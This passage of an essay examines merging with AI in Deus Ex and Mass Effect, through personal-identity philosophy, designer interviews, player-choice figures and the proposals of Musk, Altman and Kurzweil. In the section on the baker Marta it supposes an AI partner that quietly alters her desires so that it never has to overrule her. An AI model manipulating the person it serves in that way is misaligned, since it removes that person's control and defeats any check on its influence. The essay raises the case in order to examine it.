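JC and Helios might also both survive, as two people permanently sharing one body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think two people share a patient's body after surgeons cut the main connections between the halves of the brain, though others doubt it. In the game, though, if JC and Helios could still act separately, they wouldn't really have merged, and one of them might be making all the decisions.

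### The copy of Shepard in Control

In the Control ending of *Mass Effect 3*, an AI with Shepard's thoughts and memories narrates the Extended Cut's epilogue. It seems to give conflicting accounts of whether Shepard survived, since it speaks of Shepard as the man or woman it used to be but also says that Shepard's death created it.

Philosophers who think personal identity depends on psychological continuity disagree about whether copying a mind preserves the person. Sydney Shoemaker thinks a person could move to another body if a machine transferred all her mental states to it, while Peter Unger thinks she couldn't. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who has written extensively about merging with AI, agrees with Unger about transfers to a computer. "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you," she told Nautilus, calling uploading suicide.

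Suppose the Crucible had copied Shepard's mind and left Shepard on the Citadel, badly hurt but alive. Nobody would think that Shepard had become the AI, since the two could have a conversation. Now suppose Shepard dies of the wounds a minute later. The AI hasn't changed in that minute, so it is hard to see how a death elsewhere could turn it into Shepard. The actual ending differs only in that Shepard dies as the copy is made. This seems a good reason to regard the AI as a copy, though someone who believes in the rule against rivals could accept the odd result that the death does make the difference.

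Schneider uses a similar case from a story by Greg Egan. *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be Suicide*, an article about one of her essays, describes a chip called the jewel, which doctors implant at birth. By the time its owner is an adult, the jewel has learned to imitate their thoughts and behaviour. Schneider doubts that the jewel could ever be the owner, even if it works perfectly.

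Parfit would find it less important whether Shepard has survived, because the AI shares Shepard's memories and purposes, which are much of what matters. That would comfort a Shepard who mainly wants someone trustworthy to look after the galaxy, but it would offer less to one who hoped for a quiet retirement with Liara. The links would also weaken with time. After ten thousand years of commanding Reapers, the AI might have as little in common with Shepard as most adults have with themselves at age two, leaving people who had trusted Shepard under the rule of something else.

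### Schneider's case against merging

Schneider's main argument is about people who would merge for their own benefit. *Should You Merge With A.I.?* (Schneider, 2019), a New York Times essay written as if from the future, describes a package called Merge that customers can buy to transfer all their mental functions gradually to the cloud over five years. They hope to become far more intelligent and live much longer, but they will enjoy none of this if they cease to exist during the transfer.

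To survive, a customer therefore has to keep the properties that are essential to being her, and philosophers don't agree on what these are. If memory and personality are essential, a drastic upgrade could break the continuity. If the brain is essential, replacing parts of it with chips is dangerous even if her personality stays the same. In an extract from her book *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider warns that people could end their lives this way without knowing it. Their friends might not know either, because the being who left the clinic would remember buying the package and might be pleased with it.

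People who favour merging often argue that the mind is like software, which can move to new hardware unharmed. Schneider answers that a program is a list of instructions, which is abstract, like an equation, and has no location in space or time, whereas a mind exists in space and time and causes things to happen.

This counts against the claim that a person literally is a program. A defender can reply that a person is the running of a program, which is a physical event in a particular place. But if the same program runs on two computers at once, those are two events. So the revised claim doesn't show that the customer has moved to the cloud, because what runs there may be a second person.

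Schneider also raises the possibility that microchips can't support consciousness, the felt side of experience. If they can't, replacing the wrong part of the brain would leave a being that behaved like the customer but felt nothing. She says the parts that handle working memory and attention may be unsafe to replace. JC, who apparently keeps his brain, runs less of this risk than the AI in Control, which has no brain.

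The strength of her argument depends on what a person gives up by merging. A healthy professional who buys Merge to keep her job risks decades of life on an unsolved philosophical problem, which seems foolish. Shepard is bleeding to death on a space station, so even a small chance of surviving as the AI in the Control ending would be better than none, if survival were all Shepard cared about.

### One chip at a time

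Many people would feel safer merging slowly. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) imagines someone who adds a chip to improve her working memory, another years later to connect her to the internet, and then more and more. Schneider asks, "At what point will you even be you?" She doesn't think a few chips would do much harm. But drawing on Parfit, she told TNW (2019) that putting the limit at 15 per cent of the brain, or at 75, seems arbitrary.

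Even if no single chip kills the customer, she may not survive all of them, because small changes can add up to a large one even when nobody can say where it happened. An optimist can argue that she is alive after the first chip, therefore after the second, and so on to the last. But the same reasoning would prove that a man can't go bald by losing one hair at a time.

The optimist's better reply is that everyone changes gradually anyway. Suppose that each year of upgrades leaves a woman with nine-tenths of the memories, beliefs and aims she had the year before, and that the losses fall evenly. After five years she has 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of what she started with, and after 22 years she has less than 10 per cent. Yet she is always close to the person she was a year earlier, so her psychological continuity never breaks. An old woman may have kept just as little of her childhood mind,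 but we don't say that the child died.

This reply seems right about survival. If psychological continuity keeps people in existence, going slowly helps, and JC's sudden merger is more dangerous than Merge would be. The reply is less reassuring about what the woman would lose. At 30 she might care very much that almost none of her present aims will matter to her at 52. Ordinary ageing changes people's aims too, but nobody designs those changes. With the chips, someone other than her may decide what each upgrade will change.

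### Surviving without deciding

*Mass Effect 2* has a crude example of a living body controlled by somebody else. In the middle of a battle, a Reaper called Harbinger takes over its soldiers with the words "assuming direct control". A soldier's body keeps firing, but the soldier no longer decides where to aim. Den of Geek compares Harbinger to a player, who also comes back in a new body after each death.

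A friendlier partner would make this harder to spot. For example, a woman who runs a bakery might have an AI in her head that makes some of her decisions.

If an AI makes 1 per cent of Marta's decisions, who is in charge depends on which ones it makes. If it reminds her to order flour and picks the quickest road to work, she is plainly in charge. If it decides whether she marries, whether she sells her bakery and how she votes, it runs her life, even though she makes the other 99 per cent.

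At 50 per cent, they might divide the work as business partners do, with Marta baking and hiring while the AI handles the money. We would have to watch them disagree to find out who is in charge. Suppose she wants a second shop and the AI thinks it's a mistake. If she can open it anyway, she is in charge. But if she wakes up one morning no longer wanting it, without having heard any argument against it, the AI may be in charge.

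Marta could still be in charge even if the AI's share is 99 per cent. She might have decided to keep a bakery in her own town, close on Sundays and never sack anyone to save money. The AI does the rest within those limits, explains any decision she asks about and stops when she tells it to. If her 1 per cent covers only the colour of the napkins, she has little say in how the bakery is run.

We therefore learn very little from the number of decisions. It would be more useful to know who sets the aims, who prevails when they disagree, and whether Marta can identify and undo the AI's decisions. Even this evidence could mislead, because an AI that altered her desires would never have to overrule her, and the record would show no disagreement, just as if it had served her faithfully. Somebody would have to disconnect the AI for a while and ask Marta whether she stood by what they had done together.

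After JC merges with Helios, his change of mind about democracy could be his own or Helios's, and nobody can check which. He walked away to think before the merger, and that is better evidence of who was deciding than anything he says afterwards.

### Ryder and SAM

*Mass Effect: Andromeda* (2017) includes a test rather like Marta's. The player chooses to play as one of the Ryder twins, who have travelled to another galaxy with a colonising expedition. Their father, Alec, dies early on, and the chosen twin inherits his job as Pathfinder, or chief scout, and his AI, SAM.

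SAM runs on a bank of servers aboard the twins' ship and reaches Ryder through a neural implant. In the game's reference entries, reproduced on the Mass Effect Wiki, SAM says it can feel what Ryder senses and create signals in Ryder's nerves "that the body processes as its own". It can correct Ryder's balance or speed up a reaction faster than a synapse can fire. Yet SAM has its own voice and hardware, and if Ryder died, SAM's command access would pass to the next Pathfinder. This isn't a merger, because the two can still act separately.

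Ryder and SAM are nevertheless very close. SAM describes their relationship as symbiotic, according to the Mass Effect Wiki's *Ryder Family Secrets*, but it isn't equal. When the alien villain, the Archon, traps Ryder, SAM breaks the trap by temporarily killing Ryder, according to the Mass Effect Wiki. An AI that can stop Ryder's heart to save Ryder's life could presumably stop it for another reason. The expedition knows that such links are risky, since Pathfinders normally go through extensive psychological training before they receive one. Ryder gets SAM in an emergency, although Cora Harper had been the likely successor.

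Near the end, the Archon cuts Ryder's link to SAM. According to the Mass Effect Wiki's *Meridian*, Ryder can barely walk, then collapses, and will die unless the other twin can send a signal to reset the implant. SAM had mistakenly taken over some of the body's functions. The reset gives them back, and Ryder's heart restarts. Before the link was cut, Ryder relied on SAM to operate the alien machines that control the local planets. Without SAM, Ryder fails twice to open a door, succeeds painfully on the third attempt, and soon commands a whole alien fleet the same way.

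Although Ryder's body had come to depend on SAM to a frightening extent, Ryder's will apparently hadn't. Ryder disowns nothing the two did together and carries on with the same mission. The test is short, and someone fighting for their life has little time to reconsider their values, but it is better evidence than JC's case can ever offer.

Alec may be the least visible influence on the pair. He locked parts of SAM's memory before he died, so for much of the game neither SAM nor Ryder knows what the AI was really for. Someone who asks only whether the human or the machine is in charge could easily overlook Alec's role in setting SAM up.

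### Was anyone ever separate?

In *The Contemporary Epic Mode*, Melnic (2018) calls Ryder and SAM a merger so thorough that Ryder no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*. He argues that heroes in older quest stories find immortality within themselves, whereas Ryder and Alec gain it from outside by joining with a synthetic form of life, which turns a humanist myth into a posthumanist one.

Alec's immortality is doubtful. He is dead, and the implant gives Ryder an intimate record of him. Ryder can relive Alec's memories exactly as Alec saw them, but nobody supposes that this turns Ryder into Alec. Philosophers call this kind of recall quasi-memory, which is like remembering an experience except that someone else may have had it.

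Melnic's stronger point is that the player, like Ryder with the implant, thinks with the help of a machine, in what Melnic calls "networks of distributed cognition". A critical posthumanist can extend this to everyone. People think with languages they didn't invent, rely on friends to talk them out of bad ideas and forget appointments without a diary. On this view, Marta was never the sole author of her decisions, even without the AI.

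One difficulty with the proposal to disconnect the AI and ask Marta what she thinks is that the disconnected Marta isn't automatically the true one. A man who stops taking his antidepressants may reject every plan he made while on them, and his friends might reasonably trust the earlier plans more. Nobody has an unaided self to consult, so Marta's answer can only be one piece of evidence.

But depending on many influences is different from depending on one, because Marta can check her friends, her diary and her newspaper against each other. If a friend gives her bad advice, her sister may tell her so. None of them can act directly on her nerves, and she can give up any of them without her heart stopping. If everything reached her through an AI partner, she would have nothing to check it against, even if her self had already been a mix of many influences.

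## Whether the games promote transhumanism or criticise it

A player can think that merging with an AI is a terrible idea and still believe that *Deus Ex* promotes it. Critics judge whether a game promotes or criticises merging by looking at what its makers intended, what happens in the story, what the rules reward and what players come away believing, and these can support different conclusions.

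Jason Rohrer meant his small game *Immortality* (2007) to challenge people who want to live for ever. The player can choose immortality, then stacks blocks until boredom makes death look attractive. Rohrer told Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, that transhumanism is "the same old snake oil". In *Video Games and the Transhuman Inclination*, Geraci (2012) also counted the comments on The Escapist, the website that released the game. Of the 38 that took a position on immortality, 28 favoured it, and one player thought the game strongly supported choosing it. Many of the players who favoured immortality had probably done so before they played, so their comments don't show that the game persuaded anyone.

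### What the makers intended

Sheldon Pacotti, the lead writer of *Deus Ex* and *Invisible War*, told Geraci that a worthwhile game story has to allow a "spectrum of contradictory viewpoints". He described the Helios ending as suited to a player who "lusts for power" and wants to impose order on the planet as part of a god-like machine. A player who recoils from the transhumanists, who Pacotti said created augmentations to control people, can instead plunge the world into a dark age. Pacotti wanted players to decide for themselves what to make of this future.

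An advocate of merging would be unlikely to say that it suits people who lust for power. That description is also unfair to many of the players who chose Helios, including the Rock Paper Shotgun critic who was trying to save billions of people from a blackout. Before he wrote the script, Pacotti had read about the predictions of Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, two technologists who expect people to upload their minds. He was always sceptical, having noticed that their predicted dates for this change fell within their own expected lifetimes.

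Austin Grossman, another of the game's three writers, spoke to the Independent ten years after Pacotti's interview. *Brain implants, dark conspiracies, and digital gods* (Dodds, 2022) reports him saying that the writers never meant the three endings to feel satisfying. They wanted to make players uncomfortable so that players would question their own biases and beliefs. Grossman traces the game's morality to film noir, in which the rich are "vicious and empty and undeserving" and people without power have occasional moments of dignity.

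Grossman and Pacotti were both speaking long after the game came out, and Grossman was annoyed with Elon Musk at the time. But what they say fits the finished game, which gives one of its endings a quotation from Milton's Satan. The writers don't seem to have been promoting transhumanism. This doesn't show that they were warning against merging in particular, because Grossman was uncomfortable with all three endings, and two of them involve no merger. He and Pacotti both seem more worried about who has power than about technology in people's heads.

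The makers of *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* (2011), a prequel about mechanical augmentation, were even less committed to a position on transhumanism. The game's hero, Adam Jensen, is a security chief whose employer rebuilds him with machine parts after an attack nearly kills him. The lead designer, Jean-François Dugas, said the point was "not to make a statement or be moralistic". Mary DeMarle, the lead writer, had to research transhumanism when she joined the team. She came to think people should decide for themselves whether to be augmented, but said she would probably not replace a healthy limb with a cybernetic one.

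BioWare's intentions for *Mass Effect 3* are harder to establish. In a statement in Game Informer's *BioWare to Discuss Mass Effect 3 Endings* (2012), the director, Casey Hudson, said the studio had always intended a "bittersweet" ending because of the scale of the war and the theme of sacrifice. According to GameWatcher's *Hudson* (2012), he said in the same statement that the team had aimed for something "inspiring and uplifting". Hudson had also wanted people to argue about the ending. GamesRadar+'s *BioWare defends Mass Effect 3 ending, welcomes feedback for DLC* quotes him saying that he didn't want the game to be forgettable, and that the debate over what the endings mean was part of the excitement.

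Hudson's hopes for players were much more optimistic than Grossman's, but an uplifting ending doesn't have to be an argument for Synthesis, since the player can also win by destroying the Reapers. The Catalyst's thin case also isn't a reliable sign that BioWare wanted players to distrust it. According to Gameranx, the writer Mac Walters first wrote the scene as a long conversation in which the player could ask many questions and get answers. He and Hudson then decided to keep it "high level" and left many of the answers out.

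Other developers disliked the result. Patrick Moran, a senior gameplay designer, told TheGamer that he had sent an email challenging the ending and received no reply. Neil Pollner, a senior writer, said that to his knowledge most of the team didn't know how the game was going to end. A statement about what BioWare meant by Synthesis is therefore about what a few people at the top of the project meant. Chris Hepler did think the final choice worked, but partly because Synthesis violates everyone's bodily autonomy.

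### Does Mass Effect make augmentation seem normal?

Geraci finds support for transhumanism in the plot of the *Mass Effect* trilogy as a whole. At first, the galaxy's governments oppose AI and most kinds of human augmentation. Shepard then dies and returns as a cyborg. By the third game, the player depends on EDI, the ship's AI, and may have grown fond of her, and the ban on AI no longer matters much.

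Geraci compares *Mass Effect* players' change in attitude with the history of in vitro fertilisation. In the 1970s, the bioethicist Leon Kass condemned the scientists developing it. Kass later accepted the technique, though he still argued that people should heed their disgust at new biotechnologies. Geraci thinks that players also move from repugnance to acceptance, and that many of them notice the change and approve of it.

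He is right about EDI, but accepting her is different from wanting to merge with her. The crew comes to trust her as a colleague with her own opinions. The series also doesn't make every combination of flesh and machine seem normal. The Reapers turn captives and corpses into husks, mindless soldiers full of machinery, which are as repulsive in the third game as in the first. The last enemy in *Mass Effect 2* is a giant metal skeleton that the Reapers built from liquefied humans.

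Joker, the pilot, is another difficulty for Geraci's claim. He has a disease that makes his bones break easily, and Jerreat-Poole points out in *Sick, Slow, Cyborg* that he is never cured and never puts on a powered exoskeleton. "I don't need legs to fly," he says. During an attack on the ship in *Mass Effect 2*, the player has to control him and can only limp. Jerreat-Poole values this portrayal because science fiction often treats disability as a problem that technology will have solved.

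Joker would have been the obvious character to enhance if the writers had wanted to advertise enhancement. He relies on technology, such as his medicine and the starship he flies, but he decides what to use and what to do without. A player who likes him as he is may well wonder what the Catalyst means when it promises that organics will be "perfected".

*Posthuman = Postgender?*, the 2014 article from the journal Paidia that calls Synthesis "radically posthumanist", reaches a more mixed verdict on the trilogy. It uses a distinction the scholar Myra Seaman draws between the "popular culture posthuman" and theoretical posthumanism. In the first, which is roughly transhumanism, technology improves the body but leaves an essential humanity intact. The second, which is close to critical posthumanism, denies that any such essence exists. The article finds both in *Mass Effect*, but Shepard, who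 gets a new body and keeps the same character, is a clear case of the first.

The article uses gender to test how far the series goes beyond traditional ideas of the human. The asari have only one gender, so the designers could have made them truly strange, but according to the official art book they conceived them as "a race of beautiful, blue alien girls". EDI is a computer, but in the third game she acquires a busty android body and then a human boyfriend. Most of the species that fight beside Shepard have recognisable males and females, while the geth and the Reapers lack both gender and individuality and mostly appear as enemies.

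On this account, the trilogy presents implants as largely acceptable but keeps a conventional picture of what a person is until the last few minutes. Synthesis then discards that picture, and the animators hardly show what replaces it. It is therefore hard to treat Synthesis as the natural end of the process Geraci describes. People can get used to implants because they remain themselves, but nobody choosing Synthesis knows whether people will still be themselves afterwards.

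The series also leaves many choices to the player. *We've Forgotten Our Roots* (2023), an article about the genophage, notes that players can choose whether to cure the krogan, and that the story gives reasons for both choices. It concludes that *Mass Effect* has an "agnostic" political vision, neither utopian nor dystopian. The same seems true of the ending since the Extended Cut, which gives Destroy, Control and Synthesis each a hopeful epilogue.

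Critics have come to similar conclusions about *Human Revolution*. At the end, Jensen can do one of four things:

- expose a conspiracy to control augmented people, which cripples progress towards enhancement
- promote enhancement without any restraint
- hide the conspiracy and back the watchdogs who want to slow enhancement down
- destroy the means of control, and himself, without choosing for anyone

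Munkittrick (2011), in *The Human Future Remains Unchosen*, calls these options "All horrifying" and says none of them is the right answer. His opinion carries some weight because he did not oppose enhancement and might have been expected to read the game as supporting transhumanism. According to Smith (2015), in *Is Deus Ex Human Revolution Truly Transhuman?*, he was a programme director at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank with close ties to transhumanism.

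A blogger at Ruined Chapel doubts that either series contains much commentary on transhumanism, arguing that *Deus Ex* is mostly about a worldwide conspiracy that has nothing to do with transhumanism or AI. That overlooks Bob Page, who is conspiring in order to merge with an AI. But the Illuminati would be just as sinister without implants, and a player could finish *Deus Ex* with a strong dislike of secret societies without forming any opinion about human augmentation.

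Newer scholarship has largely shifted to other games and to how technology affects identity. Sawa (2025), in *Fragmented Minds*, studies *SOMA*, a 2015 horror game in which the hero discovers that copying his mind leaves the original behind. *Eternal sunshine and the “Gestaltized” mind* (2024) examines *NieR Replicant*, in which humanity tries to survive a plague by separating minds from bodies. Its subtitle refers to "the broken promise of the posthuman". Neither game has a merger ending, but both are useful comparisons because *SOMA* shows the player what happens to the person left behind, whereas the Synthesis ending presents its outcome in a series of cheerful images.

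### Why Synthesis looks like the prize

Players of *Mass Effect 3* must unlock the Synthesis ending by recruiting enough allies. The 2012 versions multiply the allies' total military strength by a readiness percentage, which players could raise in the separate multiplayer mode. At 50 per cent readiness, a total of 5,000 counts as 2,500, which isn't enough for Synthesis. The 2021 remaster, *Mass Effect Legendary Edition*, drops the percentage and uses the plain total, so its thresholds are higher.

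RPG Site's *Mass Effect 3 Endings guide* gives these figures:

| What the score makes possible | Original game (effective strength) | Extended Cut (effective strength) | Legendary Edition (total strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between Destroy and Control | Above 1,750 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Synthesis as a third choice | Above 2,800 | 2,800 | 6,200 |
| Shepard may survive Destroy | 4,000 | 3,100 | 7,400 |

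A player with a very low score gets only one option, which depends on whether Shepard destroyed or kept an enemy base at the end of *Mass Effect 2*. The Catalyst doesn't mention Synthesis if the score is below the threshold for it, according to Gamepressure's guide to *Mass Effect 3*. Soon after the release, the game scholar Jesper Juul listed the endings on his blog and wrote "I didn't get this one" beside Synthesis. He may have meant that he hadn't unlocked it or that he hadn't understood it.

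In most games, the best reward takes the most work to unlock. A player who has spent weeks gathering allies and then hears about a third option will naturally assume it is that reward. The path to it also lies straight ahead, between the other two paths, and the Catalyst calls it ideal.

But the game gives players with the highest scores an extra reward for choosing Destroy. If they keep collecting allies after unlocking Synthesis, they can earn a short scene, available only with Destroy, hinting that Shepard is alive. Players who care most about Shepard will see that scene as the best reward. RPG Site says that Synthesis has the most obvious advantages and that there is no absolute best ending, but suggests Destroy to anyone who insists on one.

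A Kotaku critic argues that *Mass Effect 3* has no "right" choice, and that what players choose expresses their fears, their cynicism and their hopes for the galaxy. That is an attractive way to play, but if the choice were only about players' values, it would be odd to withhold Synthesis from those who hadn't recruited enough soldiers. This scoring encourages players to see Synthesis as an achievement, but it doesn't show that BioWare thought merging was good, because the designers put a reward that is even harder to unlock in the ending where players kill every synthetic in the galaxy.

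*Deus Ex* has no equivalent score. JC can merge with Helios however he has behaved. The merger is also the easiest ending to reach, so if difficulty were a sign of approval, it would be the least favoured ending.

The rules may also favour transhumanism more broadly. Geraci argues that nearly all video games are implicitly transhumanist, because players keep gaining new powers and come back from the dead. One transhumanist told him that "levelling up" encourages people to improve themselves. Pacotti accepted the point but played it down, calling transhumanism "just another expression of power", like a double jump in a *Mario* game. His comparison exposes a weakness in the argument, because if a double jump counts as transhumanism, so does almost everything in almost every game, and we learn nothing specific about *Deus Ex*.

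Another of Geraci's respondents said that a character in an online game is sort of you and sort of somebody else, and that getting used to this might prepare people to upload their minds. A critical posthumanist could instead conclude from the same experience that the boundaries of a self were never very firm. White (2025), in *How 2B[?]*, looks for posthumanism in this relationship between player and character, using *NieR: Automata*, in which the player controls three android soldiers. Playing as someone else is compatible with both philosophies, so it isn't enough by itself to make a game promote either.

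### Geraci's survey

Besides interpreting games, Geraci spent several years following web forums and email lists and interviewing designers, players and transhumanists. He also ran a small survey through the mailing lists of two transhumanist groups, the Order of Cosmic Engineers and the Turing Church. Thirty-five people answered, but he excluded two who said they weren't transhumanists, leaving 33.

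Of these, 67 per cent, or about 22 people, believed that video games incline players towards the basic transhumanist goal of overcoming human limits through technology, and 69 per cent believed that games incline players towards a transhuman sense of self. About half thought that transhumanist ideas influence how people design and play games, and 90 per cent thought that games and virtual worlds could help to build transhumanist communities. But one worried that most keen players only want to escape reality, and another that a really good game could threaten the movement by keeping people like him or her from doing anything useful.

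The survey measures what transhumanists believe about the influence of games, not the influence itself. Those beliefs may be right, but a researcher would have to study people who play the games to find out. Geraci's respondents also had a reason to be hopeful, because members of both groups had discussed using games to spread their ideas. One member had suggested a game to introduce mind uploading to "the 'hip young crowd'".

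The forum posts are better evidence because some of them describe the posters' own experiences. One *Mass Effect* player wrote that *Deus Ex* and *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri*, a 1999 strategy game, had sparked an interest in transhumanist thought almost ten years earlier. Another person, posting in a thread about transhumanism in *Deus Ex*, had never really heard of the subject before and wanted to know more. On the forum of Kurzweil's website, someone called the first *Deus Ex* a great introduction to the movement for young people.

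*Deus Ex* has probably introduced some people to transhumanism, and a few of them stayed interested. The posts on Kurzweil's website don't show how common this is, because people whom the game put off transhumanism had little reason to join a discussion there. Geraci reports that far more people on such threads favour augmentation than oppose it, but a thread about transhumanism mostly attracts people who already find it appealing.

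According to the Discover article *I Would Hope That Saner Minds Would Prevail*, *Deus Ex* raised, for transhumanists, every issue about fusing humanity with technology that one could imagine. That is high praise, but a person can enjoy a game for raising an issue and still disagree with its position.

Some scholars expect games to have the opposite influence. In *FUTURE_IMPERFECT*, a bachelor's thesis on *Human Revolution* and its sequel *Mankind Divided*, de Gruijl (2020) argues that such dark stories can counter the usual optimism about new technology and make people more sceptical of human augmentation. De Gruijl does not claim that they will, because players read games critically and may interpret them differently. Geraci's conclusion would have benefited from similar caution, since he writes that games have already prompted conversions in "many" transhumanists' lives.

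Claims that merger endings make people want to merge with AI, or frighten them out of it, are mostly guesses without a proper test. Such a test wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could recruit people who had never played *Deus Ex*, give half of them that game and half an unrelated shooter, and ask everyone about implants and merging before playing, just after and six months later. They could also compare players who saw the Helios ending with players who saw Tong's.

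### What players chose

According to figures BioWare published for *Mass Effect Legendary Edition*, 45 per cent of players chose Destroy, 30 per cent Synthesis, 17 per cent Control and 8 per cent refusal (Dygas, 2021, *Player Choices in Mass Effect*). These figures do not necessarily show that players rejected merging with machines.

It isn't clear whose choices the figures represent. AIPT's *Bioware celebrates Mass Effect's N7 Day* (2021), reporting the same release, gives one figure as 45 per cent of players but another as 8 per cent of playthroughs. If BioWare counted playthroughs, a player who finished the trilogy four times to see everything would be counted four times. Kotaku Australia raised similar problems with an earlier set of figures from July 2021, which didn't separate newcomers from people who had played the trilogy a dozen times. By then the endings had been famous for nine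 years, and many players must have known beforehand what each one did.

Players with fewer than 6,200 points couldn't choose Synthesis, so its share among those who could was presumably higher than 30 per cent. The refusal figure may overstate how many players refused on principle, because shooting at the Catalyst also counts as refusing, and some players will do that for other reasons.

The most serious gap in the figures is that they don't record players' reasons. A player might pick Destroy because merging is wrong, because the Catalyst seems untrustworthy, because three games have been about killing Reapers, or because Shepard might live. Few players can have chosen it out of hostility to machines. In the July figures, 80 per cent had made peace between the quarians and the geth, and another 11 per cent had sided with the geth. If both sets of figures describe the same playthroughs, the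 geth were still alive in at least 36 of the 45 per cent that ended in Destroy, so at least four-fifths of the players who chose Destroy wiped out a species they had earlier decided to spare.

People who choose Synthesis needn't be transhumanists either. One reader of Push Square picked it in both the original and the remaster, and said that anything else would have felt wrong. Their favourite character was EDI, whom Destroy would have killed, so they may have chosen Synthesis more to save her than to fuse all life.

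Players' choices can also change while the story stays the same. In BioWare's 2013 figures, 37 per cent of players sided with the geth and 27 per cent with the quarians, so at most 36 per cent made peace. Eight years later, the share who made peace had more than doubled. It seems likelier that players had learned how to get the outcome they wanted than that they had become so much more peaceful. The figures for the endings may partly reflect the same kind of knowledge.

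### Elon Musk and Deus Ex

Elon Musk, who owns the brain-implant company Neuralink, called the storytelling in the original *Deus Ex* "amazing" in an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk says Overwatch is amazing* reports. He has ranked the game among his favourites and talked of hiding a copy in Tesla's cars. When somebody asked him on Twitter in 2020 whether Neuralink's implants could help deaf people to hear, he said yes, added that they could extend hearing beyond the normal range, and ended his reply with "Deus Ex".

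Grossman thinks Musk has completely misunderstood the game, and said he "obviously never did" ask the questions its endings were supposed to provoke. He told Dodds that Musk plainly sees himself as JC Denton, an ordinary man standing up to the elite, even though Musk is the one with the power. In Grossman's experience, billionaires can't see anything in fiction "that doesn't flatter them". In 2020, when Musk used a picture of JC as his Twitter avatar while denouncing lockdowns, some fans similarly complained that he was more like Bob Page.

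This may be right, but Grossman is guessing at Musk's thoughts, and Musk didn't respond when the Independent asked him about the game. The tweet mentions better hearing, which is a form of augmentation, and has nothing to do with Helios or governing the world. A player can want the game's technology without wanting to merge with an AI or rule anyone. Pacotti hoped that players would make up their own minds about the future he described, which leaves room for them to like its technology.

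The tweet also does not show that *Deus Ex* gave Musk the idea for Neuralink. He may have loved the game because he was already interested in such things, and Geraci's forum posts present the same difficulty. His case does show that a critical story can fail to put off even a devoted fan, and can supply a handy name for a technology that its writers viewed with suspicion.

Musk may have taken one of the game's warnings seriously. In 2018 he told Axios that he hoped Neuralink would help to stop governments and large corporations from monopolising AI, and JC spends *Deus Ex* fighting roughly that kind of monopoly. Grossman complains that Musk doesn't count himself among the people to worry about. The game's design makes that mistake easy, because every player, however rich, plays as JC, not Page.

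## What technologists propose and what brain implants can do

Elon Musk has described what he wants to build many times since 2016, and those descriptions are a better guide to his plans than his fondness for *Deus Ex*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil have also made proposals. All three talk about merging with AI, but they mean different things by it.

### Musk and the house cats

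Musk presented the idea at the Code Conference in California in 2016. According to the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk calls for brain computers to avoid becoming pets to AI*, he thought AI would leave people so far behind that it would treat them like pets even if nothing worse happened. ScienceAlert quotes him as saying, "I don't love the idea of being a house cat." He proposed adding a layer of AI to the brain. The cortex already works "symbiotically" with the limbic system, an older part of the brain involved in emotion, and he thought a third, digital layer could do the same.

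Musk called this layer a neural lace, a term that Nautilus' *Will This “Neural Lace” Brain Implant Help Us Compete with AI?* (2016) traces to the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks. The lace is an odd model for Musk's purpose, because people who have one in Banks's novels are still something like house cats, living very comfortably in a society run by far cleverer AIs.

ITPro's *Elon Musk* reports that in Dubai in 2017, Musk predicted "a closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence" and said it was mostly about bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between a brain and a computer each second. He said computers handle a trillion bits a second, while people manage about ten. He said a faster link might produce a symbiosis that "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep a machine cleverer than people doing what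 people want, and the usefulness problem is presumably how people could still contribute anything.

That April, Musk summarised his aim in a tweet that Fortune reproduces, "to avoid AI becoming other". This sounds like the Catalyst's theory of war in *Mass Effect 3*. In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, he also worried that AI might go rogue or that "a small group of people" might monopolise its power. A monopoly would be dangerous even if the AI were not "other", because the danger would come from its human owners.

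Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build the link. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* reports that at the company's public launch in July 2019, he said it would treat diseases first, but that its larger purpose was to "secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI". He also presented merging as a choice. *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes him as saying that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that with a fast enough interface "we will have the option to go along for the ride".

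An option to merge is much better than Synthesis, which gives the inhabitants of the galaxy no choice. Musk may not have chosen the words "along for the ride" with care, but they usually describe a passenger. They leave open whether a person with the interface would help decide where civilisation goes or would just understand more of what was happening.

Musk's recent announcements have been more medical. In March 2026, he wrote that Neuralink was restoring speech to people who had lost it, according to ForkLog's *Neuralink Patient Plays World of Warcraft Using Mind Control*. But he doesn't seem to have dropped the larger aim of merging humans with machines. *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story by Ashlee Vance, a Musk biographer who has visited Neuralink dozens of times since 2018, describes the company's first patient. According to the magazine's introduction, Musk thinks the patient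 portends a future in which humans and machines become one.

### Altman's merge has already started

In 2017, Altman published an essay also called *The Merge*. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year in which humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the merge was a gradual process rather than a single moment, and that it had begun a few years earlier. "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when," he wrote, adding that feeds determine how people feel and search engines determine what they think.

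Altman said a merge could take very different forms. People could plug electrodes into their brains, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because two species that both want to be dominant will fight if only one can be, so it would be better to have one team whose members all care about each other. Altman expects conflict because both sides would want the same thing, whereas the Catalyst expects it because organics and synthetics are different. He thought people would either work out what a successful merge looks like or serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.

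These are strange examples for Altman to give of the first stage of a merge he calls the best case. He admitted that he had become "extremely addicted to the internet" and was angry and unhappy more often. The algorithms he described pursue whatever goals their creators set, so the user is joined to a machine whose aims a company has chosen. He could reply that this merge is unsuccessful and that people still have time to design a better one. But his examples also make his claim that the merge has started much less dramatic. A phone that distracts its owner has influenced her, as a newspaper or a persuasive friend might, and she can still put it away.

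### Kurzweil's million-fold mind

Kurzweil has predicted a merger for longer than either of them. According to R&D World, he predicts in both *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that people will merge with machines by 2045, and he told the Guardian that intelligence would "expand a millionfold" by then.

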